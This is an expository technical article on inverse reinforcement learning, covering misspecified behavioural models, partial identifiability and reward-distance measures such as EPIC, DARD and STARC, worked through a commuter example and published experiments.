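# Error bounds on inferred rewards under misspecified models of human behavior

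## How a reward is inferred from behavior, and where the assumption enters

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent, often a person, wants from what the agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a numerical goal and searching for behavior that achieves it. Economists make similar inferences under the name of revealed preference, but mostly from single choices rather than sequences of them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formally stated the problem in 2000. Researchers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to study animal behavior and to train machines on tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe.

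Some users infer a reward only to build a machine that imitates the demonstrator, and a wrong reward does them little harm as long as the imitation works. Others want the reward itself, because they want to know what a person values. Both must assume a rule that links the reward to behavior. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that no such rule will ever be completely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. People misjudge odds, act out of habit and get tired. Users who want the reward itself therefore need to know how much a wrong rule can distort the reward they infer.

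### A commuter's morning

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has states (the situations a person can be in), actions, and transition dynamics τ, which give the probability of each next state after the person takes an action in a state. A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number to every transition (s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The starting state is either fixed or drawn from a probability distribution.

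A commuter can ride a direct train to the office or take a faster service with a change. The commuter makes the connection four times in five, and otherwise must either wait at the interchange for the next train or take a slow bus. Nothing further happens at the office. The discount factor γ is 0.9, which is far too steep for a real morning commute but keeps the arithmetic short.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
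|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Direct train | Office | 1 | 5 |
| Home | Connecting train | Office | 0.8 | 10 |
| Home | Connecting train | Interchange | 0.2 | 0 |
| Interchange | Next train | Office | 1 | −10 |
| Interchange | Bus | Office | 1 | −20 |
| Office | Either action | Office | 1 | 0 |

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state and stands for what the person does. Its expected return is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

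J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Always taking the direct train has an expected return of 5. Taking the connecting train, and the next train if the change is missed, returns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (−10) = 6.2 on average. Taking the connecting train, and the bus if the change is missed, returns 4.4 on average. The policy ordering of R is the ranking of all policies, including randomized ones, by J.

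The optimal value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. At home, Q* is 6.2 for the connecting train and 5 for the direct one.

### Rules that link wants to choices

A behavioral model f maps a reward function to a policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat three such models as standard because most algorithms in the field assume one of them.

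Under the optimal model, the person takes only actions that maximize Q*(s, a), so our commuter would take the connecting train every morning. When actions tie, many policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate therefore look mainly at the version of the model that gives every optimal action nonzero probability, and they ignore the exact probabilities.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

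π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. When β is near zero, the person picks each option about equally often, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the best one. With β = 1, the commuter takes the connecting train on about 77% of mornings.

In the maximum causal entropy model, the person maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

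E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are, and α is the weight on the bonus. The solution again has an exponential form, π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q_S(s, a)/α), but with a "soft" value in place of Q*:

Q_S(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ exp(Q_S(s′, a′)/α) ]

The model uses the logarithm of a sum where Q* uses the value of the best next action. As a result, it values a state in which every action is about equally good more highly than a state with one good action and one bad one. The effect on the commuter is small. A missed change leads to a place where the wrong decision carries a penalty of 10, so with α = 1 the share of mornings on the connecting train drops from 77% to about 75%. Skalse and Abate defend the model with a similar pair of train routes, arguing that a person with limited reasoning ability may well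 prefer the plan that is harder to get wrong.

Sometimes the data are judgments instead of actions. A person looks at two trajectories (two complete records of states and actions) and picks the better one. The usual choice model here is named after Bradley and Terry. If G(ξ) is the discounted sum of rewards along trajectory ξ, then

P(ξ₂ preferred to ξ₁) = exp(βG(ξ₂)) / ( exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂)) )

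Under this model, the labeler errs most often when the two returns are close. The model gives choice probabilities over pairs rather than a policy, so it is not strictly a behavioral model, but it likewise specifies how the human's choices depend on the reward.

### From choices back to a reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the common way of running a behavioral model in reverse, which is maximum-likelihood fitting. The reward depends on unknown parameters θ. The learner observes n pairs of states and actions, assumes a policy π̃ for each possible θ, and picks the θ under which the observed actions were most probable:

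θ̃ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ −log π̃(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Suppose the learner is given everything in the table except the reward for the direct train, θ. It assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and observes 1,000 mornings. The commuter takes the connecting train on 769 of them. The likelihood peaks where the predicted share equals the observed one, so 6.2 − θ = log(769/231) ≈ 1.2, and θ̃ is 5, which is correct.

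For most theoretical purposes the details of the algorithm can go. In the abstract picture that Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, there is a true reward R* and a true behavioral model g, so the person's behavior is g(R*). The learner assumes a model f. With unlimited data it arrives at some reward R_H that explains the behavior under its own assumption:

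f(R_H) = g(R*)

The equation covers any algorithm that is built on f and converges to a reward that fits, but it does not cover small samples. R_H can differ from R* for two distinct reasons.

One problem is partial identifiability. Even when f and g are the same function, several rewards may produce the same policy, and further observation cannot distinguish them. Which of these rewards the learner picks depends on the details of its algorithm.

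The other is misspecification, which means that f and g differ. Suppose the commuter follows the maximum causal entropy model, with a true reward of 5 for the direct train. The commuter then takes the connecting train on 74.6% of mornings, and the Boltzmann learner infers a reward of 5.12 for the direct train, an error small enough to ignore. Suppose instead that the commuter takes the direct train without thinking on half of all mornings and is Boltzmann-rational on the rest. The connecting train's share falls to 38%, and the learner infers 6.67, so it wrongly ranks the direct train above the connecting one.

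In both cases the learner's model fits the data perfectly. The same is possible for any policy π that gives every action some probability. One reward that produces a perfect fit is (1/β) log(π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)), where the maximum is over the actions in state s. The most probable action in each state then earns 0, and every other action earns 0 or less. So the optimal value of an action is its immediate reward, and the Boltzmann-rational policy for this reward is π. If the reward can be any function, a Boltzmann learner can therefore explain nearly any behavior, and a bad assumption does not necessarily produce a bad fit.

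Hong and colleagues study only misspecification. They assume that a unique parameter fits best, acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and treat identifiability as a separate matter. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the uniqueness assumption. Their objection is strong when the reward may be any function of the transition, but much weaker when the reward has only a few parameters, as with the single unknown number above, because a unique best fit is then common.

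### Changes to a reward that leave the policy ordering alone

Some differences between R_H and R* do not matter. If two rewards rank all policies the same way, they lead to the same choices between policies in the same environment. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve its ranking of policies.

Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. For the commuter, let Φ be −10 at the interchange and 0 elsewhere. The reward for missing the change drops from 0 to −9, and the reward for then catching the next train rises from −10 to 0. One version describes a person who hates waiting, the other a person who hates missing connections. The check takes two lines:

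The sum Σ γᵗ( γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ) equals −Φ(s₀), because every later term cancels against its neighbor. So J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)], and every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant.

S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value for each state and action. For example, the connecting train gives a reward of 10 when the connection works and 0 when it fails, for an expected value of 8. Giving 8 in both cases keeps that expected value. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to transitions that never occur.

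J(π) = Σ γᵗ E[ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], and each term depends on R only through its average given sₜ and aₜ. That average stays the same, so J′(π) = J(π).

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by some c > 0.

Expected return is linear in the reward, so J′(π) = cJ(π).
Since c is positive, J′(π₁) > J′(π₂) exactly when J(π₁) > J(π₂).

Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two rewards have the same policy ordering, for given dynamics and discount rate, if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The "only if" part follows largely from counting dimensions. J(π) is the dot product of two vectors, one listing the reward for each transition and the other listing how often π makes each transition, discounted by time. As π varies, the frequency vectors form a region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers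 of states and actions. Two linear functions can rank the points of such a region identically only if one equals a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. The multiple corresponds to scaling, and shaping and redistribution account for all remaining differences between the two rewards.

In the commuter's case, a reward function is a list of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers, one for each conceivable transition. Shaping and redistribution together account for 15 of the 18 dimensions. The other three are the differences in optimal value between the two actions, one for each state.

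A learner can infer exactly those three numbers from a Boltzmann-rational policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and that the same holds for the maximum causal entropy policy. Scaling the reward does change both policies. If every reward in the table doubles, the Boltzmann commuter's share on the connecting train goes from 77% to 92%. The learner must know β to infer the scale, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward. When the assumed model is correct, a learner using either of these models may therefore be far from the true reward in 15 of 18 dimensions and still recover the policy ordering.

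The reassurance holds only for the environment where the learning took place, because shaping depends on γ and redistribution depends on τ. If the change started to work only half the time, rewards of 10 and 0 would average 5, while rewards of 8 and 8 would still average 8.

Pairwise comparisons narrow down the reward further. Skalse and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons between complete trajectories from the start do not determine the rewards of transitions that the person can never reach, and they also allow a limited form of shaping, in which Φ takes the same value at every starting state. Neither kind of comparison allows redistribution among outcomes that do occur, because the labeler judges a successful change and a missed one separately. These results depend heavily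 on the exact form of the noise, because how much worse one trajectory is than another is inferred from how often the labeler picks it. A labeler who never erred would therefore provide less information than one who errs exactly as the formula describes.

The optimal model leaves the most ambiguity about the reward. All three changes preserve the optimal policy, and so does any other change that keeps the same actions best in every state. If the reward for the direct train drops from 5 to 4, the optimal commuter behaves exactly as before. But the direct train is now worse than taking the connecting train with the bus as a fallback, which is worth 4.4, whereas before it was better. A learner that correctly assumes optimality can therefore recover the best policy and still rank the others wrongly. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity arises in every environment except one with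 a single state and two actions.

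## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

A learner with a slightly wrong behavioral model will almost never recover the true policy ordering exactly, so we need a distance between reward functions to measure how far its inferred reward R_H is from the true reward R*.

One way to compare an inferred reward with the true one is to train a policy on the inferred reward and score it with the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and lists its faults. Training takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may come from the training procedure rather than the reward. A policy can also score well even when the inferred reward is wrong. Suppose a user ranks three places A, B, C and the learner infers A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later closes, it goes to C, which the user likes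 least.

### Euclidean distance

A reward function is a list of numbers, so the obvious way to measure the distance between two of them is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The commuter's reward function R, with zeros for transitions that cannot happen, has length √(5² + 10² + 10² + 20²) = 25. R and 100R are therefore 99 × 25 = 2,475 apart, although they rank all policies identically. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.5, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

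Potential shaping causes the same problem. The commuter who hates waiting and the commuter who hates missing connections have the same policy ordering, but their reward functions are 16.8 apart even if we count only the transitions that can occur.

Hong and colleagues measure error by the Euclidean distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this distance can be very small for opposite rewards and very large for equivalent ones. The objection matters less when the learner already knows every reward but one, as with the direct train, because the known rewards rule out rescaling and shaping.

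A better measure would be zero for any two rewards with the same policy ordering. Mathematicians call such a measure a pseudometric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, it may be zero for two functions that are not identical. The three main proposals are all pseudometrics, and they share a recipe:

1. Canonicalize: replace each reward with a standard representative, so that equivalent rewards become the same.
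2. Normalize: divide by the size of the result, so that scale drops out.
3. Compare: measure how far apart the two results are.

They differ mostly in the first step.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, in 2020. It removes potential shaping by subtracting averages. Choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions, for example uniform ones. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, with the action and the next state both drawn at random, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical reward is

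C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

To see why shaping drops out, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and write Φ̄ for the average of Φ. Then m(s) changes by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), and M changes by γΦ̄ − Φ̄. The total change in the canonical reward is

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s′)] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ̄ − Φ̄] = 0

The other two steps happen together. EPIC draws transitions from a "coverage distribution", computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions, and converts it to a distance:

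D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not affect a correlation, so the result does not depend on scale either.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the transition dynamics out of the formula, because a learned reward may be used in an environment unlike the one that produced the data. They illustrate this with two rewards on a three-by-three grid, one of which heavily penalizes falling off a cliff. If moves always succeed, the two rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a safer route. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, whereas a rollout on the non-slippery grid would show no difference.

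Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, meaning the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are optimal for R_A and R_B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions those policies make. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is very loose. In the commuter's environment, with uniform coverage, K is 18 and 16K/(1 − γ) is 2,880, before multiplying by the size of the reward. The best and worst policies differ by only 1.8 in return, so the bound is uninformative until the distance falls far below 0.001.

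### DARD

To compute m(s), EPIC evaluates rewards for jumps between arbitrary pairs of states, including jumps that cannot happen. This is harmless if someone wrote the reward as a formula, but a learned reward's values for impossible jumps may be meaningless because such jumps never appear in the training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

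Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment instead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the comparison again uses correlation. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robotic arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

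The last term is still a problem because it pairs S′, which follows s, with S″, which follows s′, and the environment may not allow a move from one to the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three states that always follow one another in a cycle, whatever the action. Two rewards are both zero on every possible transition, but on impossible transitions the first is higher for one action and the second is higher for the other. All policies are equally good under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between the rewards is positive. Skalse and colleagues also point out that the transformed reward is not in general a shaped version of the original, so it may not have the same policy ordering. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD when they wrote.

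### STARC

The same paper introduced Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, a family of distances. Its canonical form removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling, starts from any fixed policy π and its value function V, the expected return from each state under π:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) ], with S′ drawn from the environment

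Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. The result is how much better an action is than π's average behavior in a given state, if the agent follows π afterwards.

Suppose π picks each of the commuter's two actions half the time. The interchange is then worth −15, the average of −10 and −20. At home, the direct train is worth 5 and the connecting train is worth 8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (−15) = 5.3. The canonical rewards are −0.15 for the direct train, 0.15 for the connecting train, 5 for the next train and −5 for the bus. The version of the commuter who hates missing connections has different rewards in the table but the same four canonical rewards.

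Another canonical form is the reward with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate use this one. They divide c(R) by its length to get a standardized reward s(R), unless c(R) is zero everywhere, in which case they leave it alone. The distance is then

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The factor of one half keeps the distance between 0 and 1. If neither canonical reward is zero, d equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them.

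The simplest case has one state and three actions. For example, a commuter chooses every morning between train, bus and bicycle, and nothing else changes. Shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, and redistribution can't change them because there is only one next state. Canonicalizing picks the constant that gives the list of rewards the smallest Euclidean length, which means subtracting the mean. True rewards of 3, 0 and 0 become 2, −1 and −1.

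| Inferred reward (train, bus, bicycle) | After subtracting the mean | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 103, 100, 100 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.26 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 5, 6, 4 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.71 |
| −3, 0, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 1 |

A reward that makes the commuter indifferent is exactly 0.5 away from any reward that does not. A distance of 0.5 is therefore already a bad result, because a learner could achieve it by concluding that the person does not care about anything. The reward 5, 6, 4 is orthogonal to the true one, since 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 0, and its distance is ½√2, or about 0.71.

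### Bounds on worst-case regret

The STARC distance is useful because of how it relates to regret. Regret here is the loss under the true reward R₁ from switching from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that is at least as good under the inferred reward R₂. This definition is broader than the one in the EPIC bound, which covers only optimal policies, so it also applies when training stops halfway or begins from an unusual starting point.

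Skalse and colleagues call a distance *sound* if there is a constant U such that every move of this kind satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

They call it *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such move satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires that two rewards have distance zero if all policies are equally good under each of them. Neither U nor L may depend on the rewards. The factor max J₁ − min J₁ is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the loss is measured as a fraction of that gap. A small distance guarantees low regret if the distance is sound, and low worst-case regret guarantees a small distance if it is complete.

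The second row of the table shows why the choice of moves matters. The train is the best option under both rewards, so the optimal policy loses nothing. But under the inferred reward, always taking the bus has the same return as tossing a coin between train and bicycle. Under the true reward, the bus is worth 0 and the coin toss 1.5, so moving from the coin toss to the bus loses half of the range of 3.

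Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. The proof of soundness is short. If two standardized rewards differ by at most δ on each transition, then the returns of any policy differ by at most x = δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). Writing J₁ and J₂ for returns under the standardized rewards, a move with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ [J₂(π₁) + x] − [J₂(π₂) − x] ≤ 2x

We return to the original reward by multiplying by the size of its canonical form. That size is at most a constant times max J₁ − min J₁, because canonicalizing removes every part of the reward that does not affect the ranking of policies.

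Completeness follows from the same geometry as the policy ordering, in which a policy's return is the dot product of its transition frequencies with the reward. The set of frequency vectors contains a small ball within the dimensions the set spans. We can pick two opposite points on the ball's surface that have the same return under R₂. Their returns under R₁ differ by an amount that grows with the angle between the two rewards, up to a right angle. At wider angles, the worst case is at least as bad as at a right angle.

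The uniqueness result takes one more line. Suppose d and e are both sound and complete, and let W be the worst-case regret as a share of the full range. Then

L_d · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W ≤ U_e · e(R₁, R₂)

so d is at most U_e/L_d times e. Swapping the two gives a bound in the other direction. Any two sound and complete distances are therefore equivalent up to constants, and mathematicians call them bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between rewards.

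That is true up to constants, and the constants can be large. For the commuter who boards the direct train out of habit on half of all mornings, the Boltzmann learner inferred a reward of 6.67 for that train instead of 5. Under the fifty-fifty policy, this changes the canonical rewards at home from −0.15 and 0.15 to 0.69 and −0.69. The canonical rewards at the interchange stay at 5 and −5 and make up nearly all of the length, so the STARC distance is only 0.08. Yet the learner recommends the direct train, worth 5, over the best plan, worth 6.2, which loses two thirds of the full range of 1.8. The distance weights the decisions at the interchange and at home equally, although the commuter reaches the interchange on at most one morning in five. The theorem still holds, with a U of at least 8. A small STARC distance is therefore reassuring only if we know something about U in the given environment.

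### What goes wrong with EPIC

EPIC is neither sound nor complete, because it leaves S′-redistribution in the reward.

EPIC is not complete, because it can assign a large distance to two reward functions that order policies identically. Suppose a commuter is rewarded only for taking the connecting train. The first reward function gives 10 when the connection works and 1 when it fails, and the second swaps these values. Both rank policies by how often they take the connecting train from home, so the ordering is the same. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between them is still 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards.

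The failure of soundness is more worrying. The original table R and its negative −R rank policies in opposite ways. If we add 100 to both when the connection works and −400 when it fails, no policy's expected return changes, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. The two rewards still rank policies in opposite ways, but the large shared numbers dominate the correlation, and the EPIC distance drops from 1 to about 0.06. Larger additions bring it as close to zero as we like.

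This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' regret bound, which includes the size of the reward, ‖R_A‖₂. That size grows with the addition, while the gap between the best and worst policies stays at 1.8. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured against that gap, since a loss of 1.8 is the largest possible here.

EPIC was built for changing environments, which is a fair defense of its result in the example of the opposite rewards. If the connection worked only half the time, the additions would average −150, the connecting train would be terrible under both rewards, and a small distance would be about right. This defense does not apply to the commuter who only likes the connecting train, because there the two orderings agree however often the connection works.

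A distance that ignores the environment's dynamics cannot give a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues note that in an environment where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return, so regret is zero for any pair of rewards. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the dynamics, so anyone who wants to use a reward in another environment must recompute the distance with that environment's dynamics.

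### How well the distances predict regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained reward models on synthetic data from the true reward using four methods: regression on reward labels, comparisons between trajectories, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and an imitating policy against each other. They then trained new policies on each learned reward nine times, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

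| Reward | EPIC distance from the truth | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Low distances corresponded to good policies, including in the maze that the reward models had not been trained on. The imitating policies from the two adversarial methods did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so testing only those policies would not have revealed how poor the rewards were. However, the comparison covers only four learned rewards, two good and two bad, so it is weak evidence that a distance can measure small differences in reward quality.

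Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95. In each they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and took 16 steps from the first reward of each pair toward the second, for 49,152 comparisons in total. The steps were needed because two random rewards are nearly always close to orthogonal. For each comparison they computed the regret from optimizing one reward and scoring with the other, in both directions, and averaged the two as shares of the full range. They tried 223 measures in all. These are the correlations with regret for the main ones, using Euclidean length throughout:

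| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance | 0.304 |
| Normalize only | 0.618 |
| Value-adjusted levelling only, without normalizing | 0.146 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 |

STARC does better than EPIC, though not by a wide margin. Its correlation rises to 0.873 when length is measured by summing absolute values instead of by Euclidean length. The choice of length matters far more for EPIC's canonical form, where correlations range from 0.05 to 0.83 among the normalized versions. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a measure that removes only shaping but weights each transition by its probability, so that impossible transitions have no effect. Much of STARC's advantage may therefore come from using the dynamics, regardless of how it uses them.

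The experiment's design also favored some measures over others. The random generator rescaled about 70% of the rewards, so any measure without normalization was almost certain to score poorly. The generator also produced complete tables of exact rewards, but DARD is designed to avoid unreliable values in learned rewards, so its near tie with EPIC is little evidence of how the two compare on learned rewards. The regret in this experiment involves only optimal policies, while the theorems concern the worst case over all policies.

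The distance between two rewards can't be calculated exactly in large environments, and estimates from samples can be poor. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself for a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. They did not halve the distance here, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The true distance is 0, but their estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly but are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

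### Low error on the training data

People who train reward models usually check the average error on held-out data. This average can be a poor measure of distance from the true reward because it weights each transition by how often it occurs in the data, and a policy trained on the learned reward may visit very different transitions.

The commuter example shows that a reward with a small average error can still lead to the worst policy. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 takes the bus on about seven mornings in a million, because it requires a missed connection and then a mistake that lowers the reward by 10. Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except that it gives the bus 20 instead of −20. The average error is 40 × 0.000007, or less than 0.0003 per morning. Under the learned reward, the best plan is to take the connecting train, and then the bus if the change is missed,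 for an apparent return of 11.6. The plan's true return is 4.4, the lowest of any policy. The STARC distance between the two rewards, again with the fifty-fifty policy, is 0.997.

A larger test set from the same commuter would not help, since it would contain the same proportion of bus rides. Skalse and colleagues point out that good accuracy on a test set holds only for that distribution of data, and that optimizing the reward necessarily changes the distribution.

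EPIC has the same weakness when its coverage distribution is too narrow. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this by building a reward for their maze called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, which gives more reward than the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who never goes near that spot. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from random movement, still lower than for any of the four learned rewards. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as bad as the worst of those four. The distance was large, at 0.40, only on data that mixed expert and random movement. A STARC distance estimated from sampled transitions can fail in the same way if the samples come only from places where people usually go.

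## Which errors in the behavioral model do no harm

With a distance between rewards, we can ask which wrong behavioral models are good enough. A person with reward R* behaves as g(R*), while the learner assumes f and infers some R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*). Roughly, the difference between f and g is harmless if R_H is always close to R*. Skalse and Abate make this precise in their 2024 conference paper.

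### What ε-robustness requires

Choose a distance d between rewards and a tolerance ε. The assumed model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all rewards R₁ and R₂:

1. *If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.* Here R₂ is what the person wants and R₁ is what the learner infers. The condition covers every reward that fits the behavior, so it does not matter how the algorithm chooses among them.
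2. *If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.* If the person did follow f, the learner would also end within ε of the truth.
3. *Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.* Otherwise the learner may see behavior that its model rules out. If f only produces deterministic policies and the person sometimes varies, no reward fits, and the outcome depends on the details of the algorithm.
4. *f and g are different functions.* This only keeps the terminology sensible, since a correct model is not misspecified. Skalse and Abate note that dropping it would change very little in the mathematics.

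Although the data come from g, the requirement on f alone rules out cases where the learner succeeds only by coincidence. Suppose that only four rewards are possible, two similar ones that favor the train and two similar ones that favor the bus. The learner's model predicts that one of the train lovers and one of the bus lovers will cycle, but in fact both train lovers take the train and both bus lovers take the bus. A learner that sees someone on the train infers a train lover's reward, which is close to the truth in either case. But it succeeds only because nobody cycles. If someone did, the learner could not tell whether that person was a train lover or a bus lover.

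The condition on possible policies is stricter than most applications need. A Boltzmann-rational person takes every action at least occasionally, so a commuter who never takes the bus violates the condition. Skalse and Abate expect that most reasonable algorithms would treat "never" as "very rarely" and still infer a reward.

### Harmless errors are small changes of reward

Suppose f never produces the same policy for two rewards that are a positive distance apart. Under the STARC distance, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models both have this property, because two rewards that give the same policy under either model also have the same policy ordering. Skalse and Abate prove that such an f is ε-robust to a different model g exactly when

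g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some rule that moves each reward by a distance of at most ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as f predicts for someone who wants something slightly different.

One direction of the proof starts from a rule t of this kind. The person wants R*, so the learner observes f(t(R*)). It infers some R_H with f(R_H) = f(t(R*)). Since f gives the same policy for both, d(R_H, t(R*)) = 0. The triangle inequality then gives

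d(R_H, R*) ≤ d(R_H, t(R*)) + d(t(R*), R*) ≤ 0 + ε.

The other conditions hold because rewards with the same policy under f are at distance 0, every policy of g is also a policy of f, and we assumed that f and g differ.

For the other direction, suppose f is ε-robust to g. f can produce each policy g(R), so we can pick a reward t(R) such that f(t(R)) = g(R). By definition, whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the two rewards are within ε of each other. Taking R₁ = t(R) and R₂ = R, we get d(t(R), R) ≤ ε.

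The rule t must keep every reward within ε, so a small error for one reward does not establish robustness. For the commuter who boards the direct train out of habit on half of all mornings, the Boltzmann learner inferred a reward at a STARC distance of only 0.08 from the true one. If we change one entry in the table so that the commuter minds the bus no more than the next train, only the choice at home matters. The commuter prefers the connecting train by 1.2, but the learner infers a preference for the direct train, so the two rewards order all policies oppositely and the distance is 1. The Boltzmann model is therefore not ε-robust to this habit for any ε below 1.

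The theorem needs its assumption about f because, if f can produce the same policy for rewards up to ε apart, moving rewards by at most ε only guarantees an error of at most 2ε. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate show that a wrong model can even do better than the right one. Suppose the person behaves identically under two rewards that are 2ε apart, and the learner's wrong model links that behavior to a reward halfway between them. The learner is then always within ε of the true reward, while a learner with the correct model could pick the wrong one of the two and be off by 2ε. A wrong model cannot have this advantage when ε is zero.

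### Recovering the whole policy ordering

If ε is zero under the STARC distance, R_H must rank all policies exactly as R* does. Skalse and Abate (2023) used this standard and found that the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong value of β, which they call the temperature parameter.

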